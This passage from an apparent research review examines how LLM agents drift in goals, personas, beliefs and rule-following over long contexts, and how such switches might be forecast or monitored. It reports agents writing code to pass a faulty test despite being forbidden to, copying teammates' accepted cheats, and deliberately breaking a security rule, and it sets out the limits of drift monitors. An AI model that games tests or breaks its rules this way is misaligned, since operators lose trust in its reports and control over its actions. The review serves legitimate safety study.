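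Over 30 steps of pressure, only GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the other models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. The newer models then continued a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, taking ten more steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted drift on their own, generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

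Most models' results varied widely between runs. This would happen near a switch point, where small differences decide which way a run goes, but also with noisy gradual drift. Every takeover used the same 30-step history, so the test does not show whether five steps of drift would have been enough.

In the temporary-goal test, the agent had to minimize emissions and then return to maximizing profits. Menon and colleagues used temporary phases of 16 and 32 steps, which gives a rough test of whether drift depends on the length of the phase. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably after either length, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 32 steps. In the takeover version, GPT-4o-mini completed the temporary phase and ten more steps before a newer model continued the task. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift after both phase lengths, while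 the reasoning version of Gemini did so only after 16 steps.

More contrary history therefore led to more drift, but two lengths are too few to locate a threshold, and the 16-step averages may cover only five runs each. The drift score also rises with the length of the phase for a reason that has little to do with goals. In the 32-step takeovers, models spent each new budget on profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use all their funds.

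Suppose budgets and prices never change and GPT-4o-mini bought only low-emission stocks. A newer model that bought the right stocks for ten quarters and sold nothing would score 0.72 after the shorter history, because 26 of the 36 quarters' money was inherited, and 0.81 after the longer one (42 of 52). A larger inherited portfolio can therefore look like a stronger pull toward the old goal.

### One goal or the other

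The goal-reversal test gives the best evidence of all-or-nothing behavior. After a model had pursued profits for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues edited its original system prompt to ask for minimal emissions, without announcing the change, and let it continue for ten more steps. They counted a run as adopting the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. They chose this yes-or-no measure because runs almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly, and mixtures were "exceedingly rare".

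The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. In one run it wrote that it had "been doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks. The outcome depended largely on the model. The test used only one length for the first phase, so it could not show whether any one model has a threshold length at which its outcome changes.

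The task itself also pushes behavior to extremes. Under the prompt's instructions, the agent must spend everything on one goal and ignore the other, so even an agent that only slightly preferred one goal should spend all its money on it. All-or-nothing trades would therefore result from model selection, but also from an agent weighing both goals and then following this instruction.

How well a model obeyed its system prompt in a short context poorly predicted its later drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model a system prompt asking for profits, followed directly by a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models resisted drift better but usually followed the user in this test. The belief dynamics formula allows for this, since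 two models can behave alike at first but switch after very different amounts of evidence.

The results also depended on the task. In an emergency-room simulation with five seeds, the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while the pressure pushed it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable lingering drift after a pressured history. Menon and colleagues mainly attribute this to sorting a queue being simpler than trading. It may also have helped that the agent had no inherited portfolio to sell, since patients leave the queue as doctors see them.

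### Personas in long coding sessions

To measure persona drift, Ding and colleagues had another model score the answers to their test questions from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). The drift gap is the score after filler text minus the score after a real coding session. Their main comparison covered 23 models from ten organizations and one session of 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Among the 22 models they measured at all 12 points in the session, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83.

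They also tested four Claude models at eight points early in the session, which is the closest we have to a dose-response curve for personas. Each result compares 25 answers given after the session with 25 given after filler.

| Agent steps | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
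| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6 seems to change between steps 5 and 25 and then stay roughly level, as it would after crossing a threshold. But the 95% intervals are wide, from −0.40 to 0.48 at step 5 and from 0.20 to 1.12 at step 25, so the data also allow a gradual rise. Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted at the first step, so there is no earlier period of normal behavior for comparison.

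After filler, Opus 4.1 already answered in the style that counts as drifted. Its average score of 0.88 was the lowest of all 23 models and had little room to fall, which makes the model appear stable. But when Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, its typical reply was at least seven times as long after a coding session as after filler.

The changes do not look like one character replacing another. Across six models that drifted, the gap was 0.61 for questions about coding preferences and experiences but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" The models still identified themselves as usual but spoke more freely about what they liked. In Qwen3-32B, steering along the Assistant Axis moved the activations back toward the Assistant but did not restore the usual answers. If the drift came from a change in a single hypothesis about who is speaking, these behaviors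 should have changed together.

Ding and colleagues then followed Claude Sonnet 5 through 57 sessions. The drift was present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way in, and declined slightly afterward. They plotted each session separately and found no trend or jump large enough to detect. At most checkpoints the model saw only a fixed window of the session, so later checkpoints contained no more text than earlier ones. Complete histories gave the same flat result. The average change from start to end was 0.01, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.18.

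Across the sessions' 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03 from before a compaction to after it, within the 0.08 margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. Compaction might have failed to reset the persona because a summary of coding work is still about coding. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated session, caused about as much drift as the real history. There was also little to reset, since Sonnet 5's average gap was about 0.17 points on a three-point scale. When five different models did the scoring, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so even its sign depended on which model did the scoring.

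The gap varies widely among newer models. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

The reminder exchange, called an anchor, takes about 78 tokens. In Sonnet 5 it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for about 100 further messages. Unrelated reminders with the same structure raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so a generic reset accounts for only part of the effect. The rest may have come from direct instruction, because the anchor states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the model is then asked about its favorite language. If the model had been adding up evidence for a fixed persona throughout a long session, such a short reminder should not undo the session's effect unless the reminder carried exceptional weight.

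### Stated beliefs and actions

A model's opinions can also drift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task, and then asked again. In some tasks, another model debated them or tried to persuade them about moral dilemmas and safety questions. In others, they read political texts or did web research. The researchers also tested the models' actions by offering tools whose use implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism.

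| Model and task | Stated beliefs that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The models' stated opinions and their actions often changed by different amounts, and neither was consistently more stable. An operator who only asked GPT-5 for its opinions after a research task would have missed most of the change in its actions. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model that is nearly undecided on a question can answer it differently when asked twice.

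Geng and colleagues varied the amount of context in both persuasion and reading tasks. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, most changes in stated belief came early, while changes in action kept increasing. If a threshold exists, changing a model's actions may take more evidence than changing its statements. The reading tasks used 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Conservative texts changed more answers as the length increased, while progressive texts tended to change an answer early or not at all.

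These percentages pool many questions and repeated runs, so they cannot show how abruptly any one answer changed. Yes-or-no answers also cannot change partially. GPT-5 also rated its agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, which allows partial changes. In debates, its ratings moved away from its original position by an average of 29 points. If the 54.7% of answers that flipped had each crossed the whole scale and the rest had not moved, the average would have been about 55 points, so many of the changes were probably partial.

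Another experiment suggests that much of the evidence in a long text is redundant. Geng and colleagues took three conservative texts and hid the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers, compared with 90% for the full texts. When it read only the relevant sentences, it changed 77% to 90%. Either part of the text was nearly enough on its own, and such redundancy is one way later evidence can come to count for less.

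### Breaking a rule step by step

The curves for policy drift are steeper. Saebo and colleagues gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favored one value over another. In one experiment, the rule required the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check, while comments in the code gave security reasons for repeating the check. Across ten runs with GPT-5 mini, the rate of deliberate violations rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task.

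No run began with a deliberate violation and all of them were breaking the rule by the ninth task, so each must have changed within eight tasks. The published averages do not show whether runs switched once or wavered first. By contrast, none of a Grok model's ten runs in the same experiment switched partway. One broke the rule on every task, and the other nine never did.

The number of tasks is also an imprecise measure of contrary evidence, because each new task added both more comments, which ranged from casual tips to notices of regulatory action, and more of the agent's own code. Length alone did not cause violations in a similar experiment on privacy, where GPT-5 mini went from no violations without the comments to almost complete violation with them.

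### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides contrary evidence from more precisely controlled experiments. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. He forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna.

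When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison could exaggerate the effect, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may be easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied how many each agent saw.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
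|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat had most of the effect, adding about 4.1 to the log-odds of cheating for gpt-4.1 and 1.9 for gpt-5.6-terra. Two more cheats added only 0.9 and 0.4. The belief dynamics formula fits both models with α at about 0.8, so the effect of each additional example shrinks quickly. This is a weak test, since a formula with three adjustable numbers can always fit three results. For all three models, the log-odds cross zero between no cheats and one, so whole numbers of cheats are too coarse to locate the switch point.

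Warnings give agents evidence against cheating. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest teammate's warning, and 2 did after two warnings. The first warning lowered the log-odds of cheating by about 2.9 and the second by about 1.9. When the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. We would expect this if acceptance had already pushed the log-odds well above zero.

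Each agent made one submission and either cheated or did not. A rate of 58% could mean that every agent had a 58% chance of cheating, or that agents nearly always cheated on some problems and almost never on others. Most of Vaid's experiments ran several agents on each problem under the same conditions, so comparing agents on the same problem would help distinguish these possibilities.

The effect persisted within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Much less of the behavior carried over through notes than through the full transcripts in Menon and colleagues' takeovers, though the tasks and models also differed.

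In all 84 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not cheat.

### Inferring permission or imitating a cheat

The clearest evidence for inference comes from agents that had nothing to imitate. Vaid showed single agents an empty record and one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence contained no example of a cheat, yet 30 of the 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence may have suggested that cheating was allowed, or only that it would work.

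Changing the label on identical code also changed behavior. The odds of copying an accepted cheat were about 22 times those of copying one that was rejected, unlabeled or accepted and then reversed. Agents often wrote that past acceptance made the approach permissible. Llama-3.1-8B's activations looked somewhat more like those of a model with permission to cheat when the record labeled the cheat as accepted. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.49 with that label and 0.35 without labels, but this result is weak because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

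Permission cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one.

These agents may have been imitating a teammate, or they may have learned a method that worked. Showing single agents a working cheat as anonymous code raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and labelling it a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. Every agent that cheated in that experiment wrote its own code, so none copied the cheat word for word, though they may have reused the idea. Agents also copied a teammate's accepted cheat more often than the same cheat presented as their own earlier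 attempt, in 84 of 84 cases against 72 of 84. Feedback from a model's own outputs would not predict this difference.

Both processes seem to occur. An agent can infer from the acceptance rule alone that cheating will succeed, and it can learn a method from an example even when the record describes that method disapprovingly.

### How close the studies come to showing a threshold

| Study | Amount of contrary context varied? | Single runs reported? | All-or-nothing behavior? |
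|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues, temporary goal | Yes, up to 64 steps | No, averages of 20 runs | Unknown |
| Menon and colleagues, takeover under pressure | No, one 30-step history | No, averages of 10 runs | Unknown |
| Menon and colleagues, temporary goal | Two lengths | No, averages | Unknown |
| Menon and colleagues, goal reversal | No, always 15 steps | One yes-or-no result per run | Yes, in nearly every run |
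| Ding and colleagues | Yes, from 1 to 1,500 steps, then 57 full sessions | Yes, by session | No, shifts were partial |
| Geng and colleagues | Yes, rounds of conversation and length of reading | No, percentages | Probably not on the 0–100 scale |
| Saebo and colleagues | Yes, over 12 tasks | Only for one Grok experiment | Required by the scoring |
| Vaid | Yes, from 0 to 3 cheats | One submission per agent | Required by the scoring |

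These results suggest that goals change at a threshold, but they don't establish it, because the evidence about dose and the evidence of all-or-nothing behavior come from different experiments. Repeating the goal reversal with first phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 steps would test both together.

The long sessions are evidence against a late switch in personas, at least in Claude Sonnet 5. A threshold in the first 25 steps remains untested because the early measurements are averages with wide margins of error. Whether individual beliefs change at a threshold is also untested because the published curves combine results from many questions.

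The evidence suggests a threshold more strongly for policies. After one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 went from rarely cheating to usually cheating, and GPT-5 mini abandoned its rule within eight tasks. To show a threshold, an experiment would need to give the model evidence weaker than a complete cheat, increase it in small steps, and run the same problem many times at each level.

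## Can a switch be forecast?

If an agent's behavior changes at a threshold, its operator will want to know how close the threshold is. Researchers use "predict" for three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Curve fitting finds a formula that matches a switch after it has happened. Held-out prediction estimates the switch point under conditions that the fit did not use. Live forecasting uses only the session so far to estimate when a switch will come, while there is still time to prevent it.

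Bigelow and colleagues achieved the first two with the belief dynamics model, but they fitted it to complete learning curves. A live forecast has to work from the early part of a single curve.

### Extrapolating the log-odds

In the earlier example, the log-odds of a persona are −6 + 0.75√N, so the switch comes after 64 examples. An observer who does not know the formula measures the log-odds three times.

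| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.63 | 2.6% |
| 20 | −2.65 | 6.6% |
| 40 | −1.26 | 22% |

A straight line through the first two points forecasts a switch at 47 examples, and one through the last two gives 58. Both forecasts are too early because each example adds less to the log-odds than the one before. An early forecast is safer than a late one, but a straight line would forecast the switch too late if the log-odds were rising faster with each example, for instance because the model had begun to copy its own replies.

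Three readings, each at twice the context length of the one before, also show how quickly the effect of new evidence shrinks. Under the belief dynamics formula, each doubling of the context adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the log-odds as the previous doubling did. The two increases here are 0.98 and 1.39, a ratio of 1.41, which gives an α of 0.5 and a forecast of 64.

This works only with very precise readings. If the middle reading were wrong by 0.2, the forecast would be 56 or 83, depending on the direction of the error. An observer who estimates a probability p by sampling n answers gets log-odds with a standard error of about

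1/√(n × p × (1 − p))

With 20 examples, reducing the error to 0.2 takes about 400 answers. With 10 examples, the same number of answers leaves an error of about 0.3, and an observer who samples only 30 answers has a 45% chance of never seeing the behavior.

Reading the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" directly, as Bigelow and colleagues did, avoids sampling answers. During a session, an operator could ask a fixed test question in copies of the context and read these probabilities, if the model exposes them. This measures what the model would say, but Geng and colleagues found that stated beliefs and actions often change by different amounts.

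Even with exact readings, the forecast may be wrong for a single session, because the formula fits averages over 100 contexts and one session's readings may scatter widely around them. The forecast also counts examples, so it assumes that future messages will carry the same kind of evidence as past ones. In a real conversation, it may be more useful to compare the remaining distance to zero with the largest jump that any message has caused so far. If the log-odds are −1.26 and one earlier message moved them by 1.5, the next message could cause a switch, regardless of the trend line.

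### Warnings from inside the network

A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, might pick up signs of a coming change before the text changes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* using repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. A loop is a convenient test case because it begins at an identifiable token.

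They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. They trained probes to fire starting 256 tokens before a loop and set each alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger it. The table covers only looping responses that raised an alarm and shows how often the first alarm came before the loop.

| Model | Probe warned before the loop | Random alarms before the loop | Median first alarm |
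|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

Simpler monitors, which looked for repeated text or unusual confidence, warned little more often than random alarms, and some warned less often. The probes therefore found an early signal in two of the three models, but it was fragile. On prompts from sources outside the training data, the share of early warnings fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. In Apertus and Llama, loops also tended to start after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly have been measuring length.

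The usual way of scoring monitors would have hidden all this, because it measures only how well a monitor separates failed responses from healthy ones. By that measure, a rule that fires when a response hits the token limit scored above 0.99 out of 1 for every model, even though the loop has used up all the remaining tokens by then.

*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports a similar signal over several turns. Across four tasks and three models, the activations of failing runs reversed direction and settled too early, which distinguished them from successful runs before either had ended. Using the signal to trigger extra reasoning at critical turns raised success on the customer service benchmark τ-bench from 24.1% to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens. The signal works during a session, but it forecasts task failure, which need not involve a change of persona, goal or policy.

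### Forecasting the first wrong answer

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails, comes closest to live forecasting of a change in behavior. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to conversations in which nine models first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages pressing them to change the answer. The first wrong answer counted as failure.

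From features such as the subject, the model and how much each message differed from the last, they estimated S(t), the chance that a conversation would survive past turn t. The risk of failure within the next two turns is then

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

For example, if S falls from 0.8 at turn 3 to 0.6 at turn 5, the risk at turn 3 is 25%. The monitor raises an alert when this risk passes a threshold chosen on the training data.

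On 140 new conversations, the monitor raised an alert before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead. It also raised one in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. A simpler rule based only on changes between messages caught 62% of the failures and raised alerts in 32% of the conversations that did not fail.

These rates look better than they would in ordinary use, because 63% of the test conversations failed. If 1% of conversations failed and the alert rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the alerts would be correct. Li and colleagues also ran the monitor on finished conversations. Its inputs include summaries of how much the user's messages shifted, and a summary that covered later turns would give the monitor information it could not have during a live conversation.

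A sudden change between messages sharply raised the risk of failure. Greater total change over the conversation appeared to protect against failure, which Li and colleagues attribute to adaptation. Part of this apparent protection may arise simply because conversations that go longer without failing have more time to accumulate change.

### The tipping formula of Johnson and Huo

The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo take a different approach. They try to calculate the switch in advance from the geometry of a model's activations. The main version of their formula is in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026). It uses three vectors from a late layer of the network:

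- C is the average of the activations over the conversation so far.
- B is the average for six sample phrases of desirable output.
- D is the average for six sample phrases of undesirable output.

The dot product of two vectors, written B·D, is larger when they point in similar directions and when they are longer. The formula estimates how many desirable phrases the model will produce before it switches:

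n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × e^(B·(C − B))

This n* counts phrases of output, unlike N*, which counts examples in the context. The formula comes from a simplified attention head, in four steps:

1. **Choose.** The head averages the text so far into one vector, and the model produces whichever of B or D has the larger dot product with it.
2. **Weight.** After a desirable phrase, the head gives the original conversation a weight of e^(B·C) and each desirable phrase a weight of e^(B·B).
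3. **Add up.** After n desirable phrases, the average is proportional to e^(B·C) × C + n × e^(B·B) × B.
4. **Solve.** The switch comes when this average has the same dot product with B as with D. Solving for n gives the formula.

The top of the fraction, C·(D − B), measures how much the conversation favors undesirable output. If it is positive, the undesirable output comes first and n* is zero. The bottom, B·(B − D), is negative if each desirable phrase pulls the average further toward D than toward B. In that case, producing desirable output eventually leads the model to switch to undesirable output. If the bottom is positive and the conversation starts out favoring B, the model never switches. The exponential compares the attention given to the conversation with the attention given to each new phrase, so more attention to the conversation delays the switch.

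Suppose C·B = 2.0, C·D = 1.4, B·B = 1.5 and B·D = 1.6. The fraction is −0.6/−0.1 = 6 and the exponential is e^0.5, or 1.65, so n* is 9.9 and the switch comes after 10 phrases. If B·D were 1.55, the switch would come after 20 phrases, and below 1.5 there would be no switch. Slightly different sample phrases could therefore change the forecast completely.

A delayed switch also depends on the lengths of the vectors. B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B, so if all vectors had the same length, the formula would never predict a delay. Transformers normally rescale their activations before each attention step. Johnson and Huo argue that this rescaling moves the switch without removing it, and they simulated a full transformer block to check. The formula predicted a switch at step 4, and in 40 of 50 runs it came at step 5. But the block had random weights, and its inputs were three-dimensional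 vectors repeated to fill a larger space, so the simulation provides little evidence about the timing in a trained model.

The formula builds on several earlier papers. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derived it for one attention head and checked it against a numerical simulation of that head. The derivation implied that saying "please" should hardly matter, because polite words have little overlap with either kind of output. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) treated the same competition as a problem in thermal physics. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extended the formula to a conversation with several parts and tested it on six small models. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) argued that a network's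 many layers amplify the effect. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) defined a switch as the moment when the model's state first crosses the boundary between two kinds of output.

### Immediate or delayed, but not when

In the main test, Johnson and Huo gave three questions on contested or harmful subjects to seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output came immediately or after a delay, but not how many phrases came before it. All seven models are small and old, and the researchers chose the sample phrases by hand.

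The definition of a switch makes the score less impressive. In the six-model paper, Johnson and Huo record a switch at the first step where the text so far has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. They forecast an immediate switch if this is already true after one generated token. Forecasting an immediate switch and observing one therefore use the same comparison, so they must agree.

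Most of the switches were immediate. In the six-model test, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A method that is right 13 times in 18 on average would get at least 16 right by luck about 9% of the time. When the researchers resampled their six phrases, the plausible range for C·(D − B) included zero for many combinations of model and question, so its sign was uncertain.

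A separate check used an AI evaluator instead of activations. The evaluator read 704 generated sentences and labeled each desirable or undesirable. Its labels agreed with the dot products in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, since a sentence that denies a false claim shares most of its words with one that asserts it. The agreement supports the idea that the dot products track meaning, but the check did not test the timing of a delayed switch.

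### What chat logs add

Johnson and Huo also analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Other researchers had already labeled the messages. An odds ratio shows how the odds of an undesirable reply change as a predictor increases, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

| Predictor of an undesirable reply | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
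|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
| User's latest message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

The result for length is evidence that conversations don't drift simply because they are long. It agrees with the experiments in which the content of the context mattered more than its length.

The other two results fit the formula, but they also fit accumulated evidence, copying and even a process in which nothing changes. If half of all conversations had a 10% chance of an undesirable reply at every turn and the other half had a 50% chance, the share of earlier replies that were undesirable would help identify which kind a conversation was. The odds of an undesirable reply would be nine times as high in the second kind as in the first, even though no conversation had switched. The size of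 an odds ratio also depends on the units of its predictor, so 4.73 being larger than 2.70 does not show that history matters more than the latest message.

Comparing replies within conversations addresses part of this problem. Undesirable replies clustered more than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels inside each conversation. The correlation between one reply and the next was 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling. The model, the user or the topic could cause this clustering.

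Johnson and Huo present the analysis as confirming predictions they had posted eleven months before the logs became public. The main text of that earlier paper says that bad output persists once it starts, but it covers a single response rather than a conversation. The log analysis uses only the message labels and does not calculate n* for any conversation, so it does not test whether the formula can forecast a switch.

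### Critical slowing down

Some systems show warning signs before they change abruptly, and these signs can be detected without a model of the system's internal workings. A ball resting in a bowl rolls back when nudged. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return after each nudge, and random nudges carry it further. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and it precedes many transitions in which a stable state gradually loses its stability. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) lists the usual signs as rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next.

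A simple model shows why autocorrelation and variance rise together. Suppose that at each step a system keeps a fraction φ of its distance from the stable level and receives a random nudge with a variance of 1. Its autocorrelation from one step to the next is φ and its variance is 1/(1 − φ²), so both rise as φ approaches 1.

| φ (autocorrelation) | Variance | Steps to recover halfway |
|---|---|---|
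| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |

As φ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) uses this growth to estimate where the transition will occur, which is the kind of live forecast an operator would want.

Two kinds of transition can occur without these signs. A large push can knock the ball out of a bowl that has not flattened. The bowl can also move too fast for the ball to keep up, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the usual indicators may fail in this case because the system never loses its stability. Similarly, one decisive message in a conversation, such as an announcement that a new person has taken over, can cause a switch from a stable state. One random token can also do this, as in the forking responses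 described earlier.

Gradual evidence may not produce the warning either. When a learner adds up evidence for fixed hypotheses, nothing pulls its log-odds back to a stable level, so there is no recovery to slow down. Its behavior would still become more variable before a switch. A yes-or-no behavior with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which in the worked example rises from 0.025 after 10 examples to 0.17 after 40. But this variance depends only on p, so measuring it adds no information beyond p. The variance also cannot exceed 0.25, so a method that looks for unlimited growth would need a different measure, such as a position in the activations.

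Critical slowing down is more plausible when a model's outputs feed back into its context. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, analyzes feedback of this kind between two people. Let q be the chance that each person tries to repair a misunderstanding, which depends on how likely the other was to try at the previous turn:

next q = 1/(1 + e^(−β(αq − κ)))

Here α is the benefit of mutual repair, β is how strongly people respond to that benefit, and κ is the burden of misunderstanding. If α × β is more than 4, both a high and a low level of repair are stable for some range of κ. With α = 2 and β = 4, repair collapses when κ rises above 1.27 and recovers only when κ falls below 0.73. A model could follow the same equation if each recent joke made it more likely to joke again.

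### Tests in conversations

Litchiowong looked for critical slowing down in 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, of which 389 ended in a personal attack. Several measures differed between the two groups, but the effects were small and some had the wrong sign. The variance in how much the speakers' vocabulary differed fell in both groups, and fell more in the discussions that ended in an attack, although the theory predicts a rise before an attack. Litchiowong explains that the variance peaks earlier and then collapses. The autocorrelation of the vocabulary difference rose, as the theory predicts.

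The signals were weak predictors of a switch. A classifier that used the first 60% of each discussion scored about 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Litchiowong moved the measurement back by one turn, the main signal was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Only one indicator was significant in a second set of discussions, from Reddit.

Evidence from language models is even more limited. *From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory post by a student, describes 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model broke its instructions in 21 of them, and in 20 of those the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. Variance did not spike beforehand, but the student recorded activations only every fifth turn, which leaves at most two readings before a typical break and would miss a brief spike.

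The post also reports that activations at turn 5 predicted later failure with 71.4% accuracy. This matches 10 correct predictions in the 14 dialogues where the model was told to avoid contractions. The model failed in nine of those 14, so always predicting failure would have been right 64% of the time.

A better test would measure recovery directly. Researchers could copy a session at many points, add one mildly contrary message to each copy, and count the turns until the probability of the usual behavior returns to its previous level. If critical slowing down occurs, recovery should take longer as the switch approaches. A learner with fixed hypotheses would not recover by itself, because the extra message would permanently shift its log-odds.

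### How far each method gets

| Study | What it predicts | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Switch point for a persona | Curve fitting and held-out steering strengths |
| Johnson and Huo, seven models | Immediate or delayed undesirable output | Made from the prompt and one generated token |
| Johnson and Huo, chat logs | Whether the next reply is undesirable | Statistical fit to past conversations |
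| Li and colleagues | First wrong answer within two turns | Forecast replayed on held-out conversations |
| De Negri and colleagues | Start of a repetition loop | Warning replayed on held-out prompts |
| *Geometry of Divergence* | Failure of a task | Signal used while the task is running |
| Litchiowong | Personal attacks between people | Group differences and a weak classifier |
| *From Drift to Snap* | Broken instructions | Patterns found afterward |

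None of these studies forecasts when an agent's persona, goal or policy will switch during a running session. Saved sessions would be enough to test whether such forecasts are possible. Researchers could cut each session off at several points, forecast the switch from the text up to the cut, and compare the forecast with what happened next. The forecast would have to be more accurate than a table of how often sessions switch at each turn. The test should also include many sessions that never switch, since a method that always forecasts a switch will look accurate on sessions chosen because one occurred.

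## Detecting a switch during a session and responding

No published method predicts when a running agent will switch, so for now an operator has to notice the change soon after it happens. A single odd step may be due to chance, but waiting for more evidence gives the agent time to do damage.

### What a monitor can watch

| Signal | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and other records of each step | Under a millisecond per step in one system | Slow drift, and wrong data that looks normal |
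| Violations of written rules | Almost nothing if a program can check the rule | Changes that break no rule |
| Answers to test questions | A model call per question, in a copy of the context | Changes in actions that the answers don't reflect |
| Scores from a judge (another model that rates the behavior) | About one model call per check | Errors that look plausible in the transcript |
| Internal activations | Little computation, but access to the model's internals | Changes in contexts unlike the monitor's training data |

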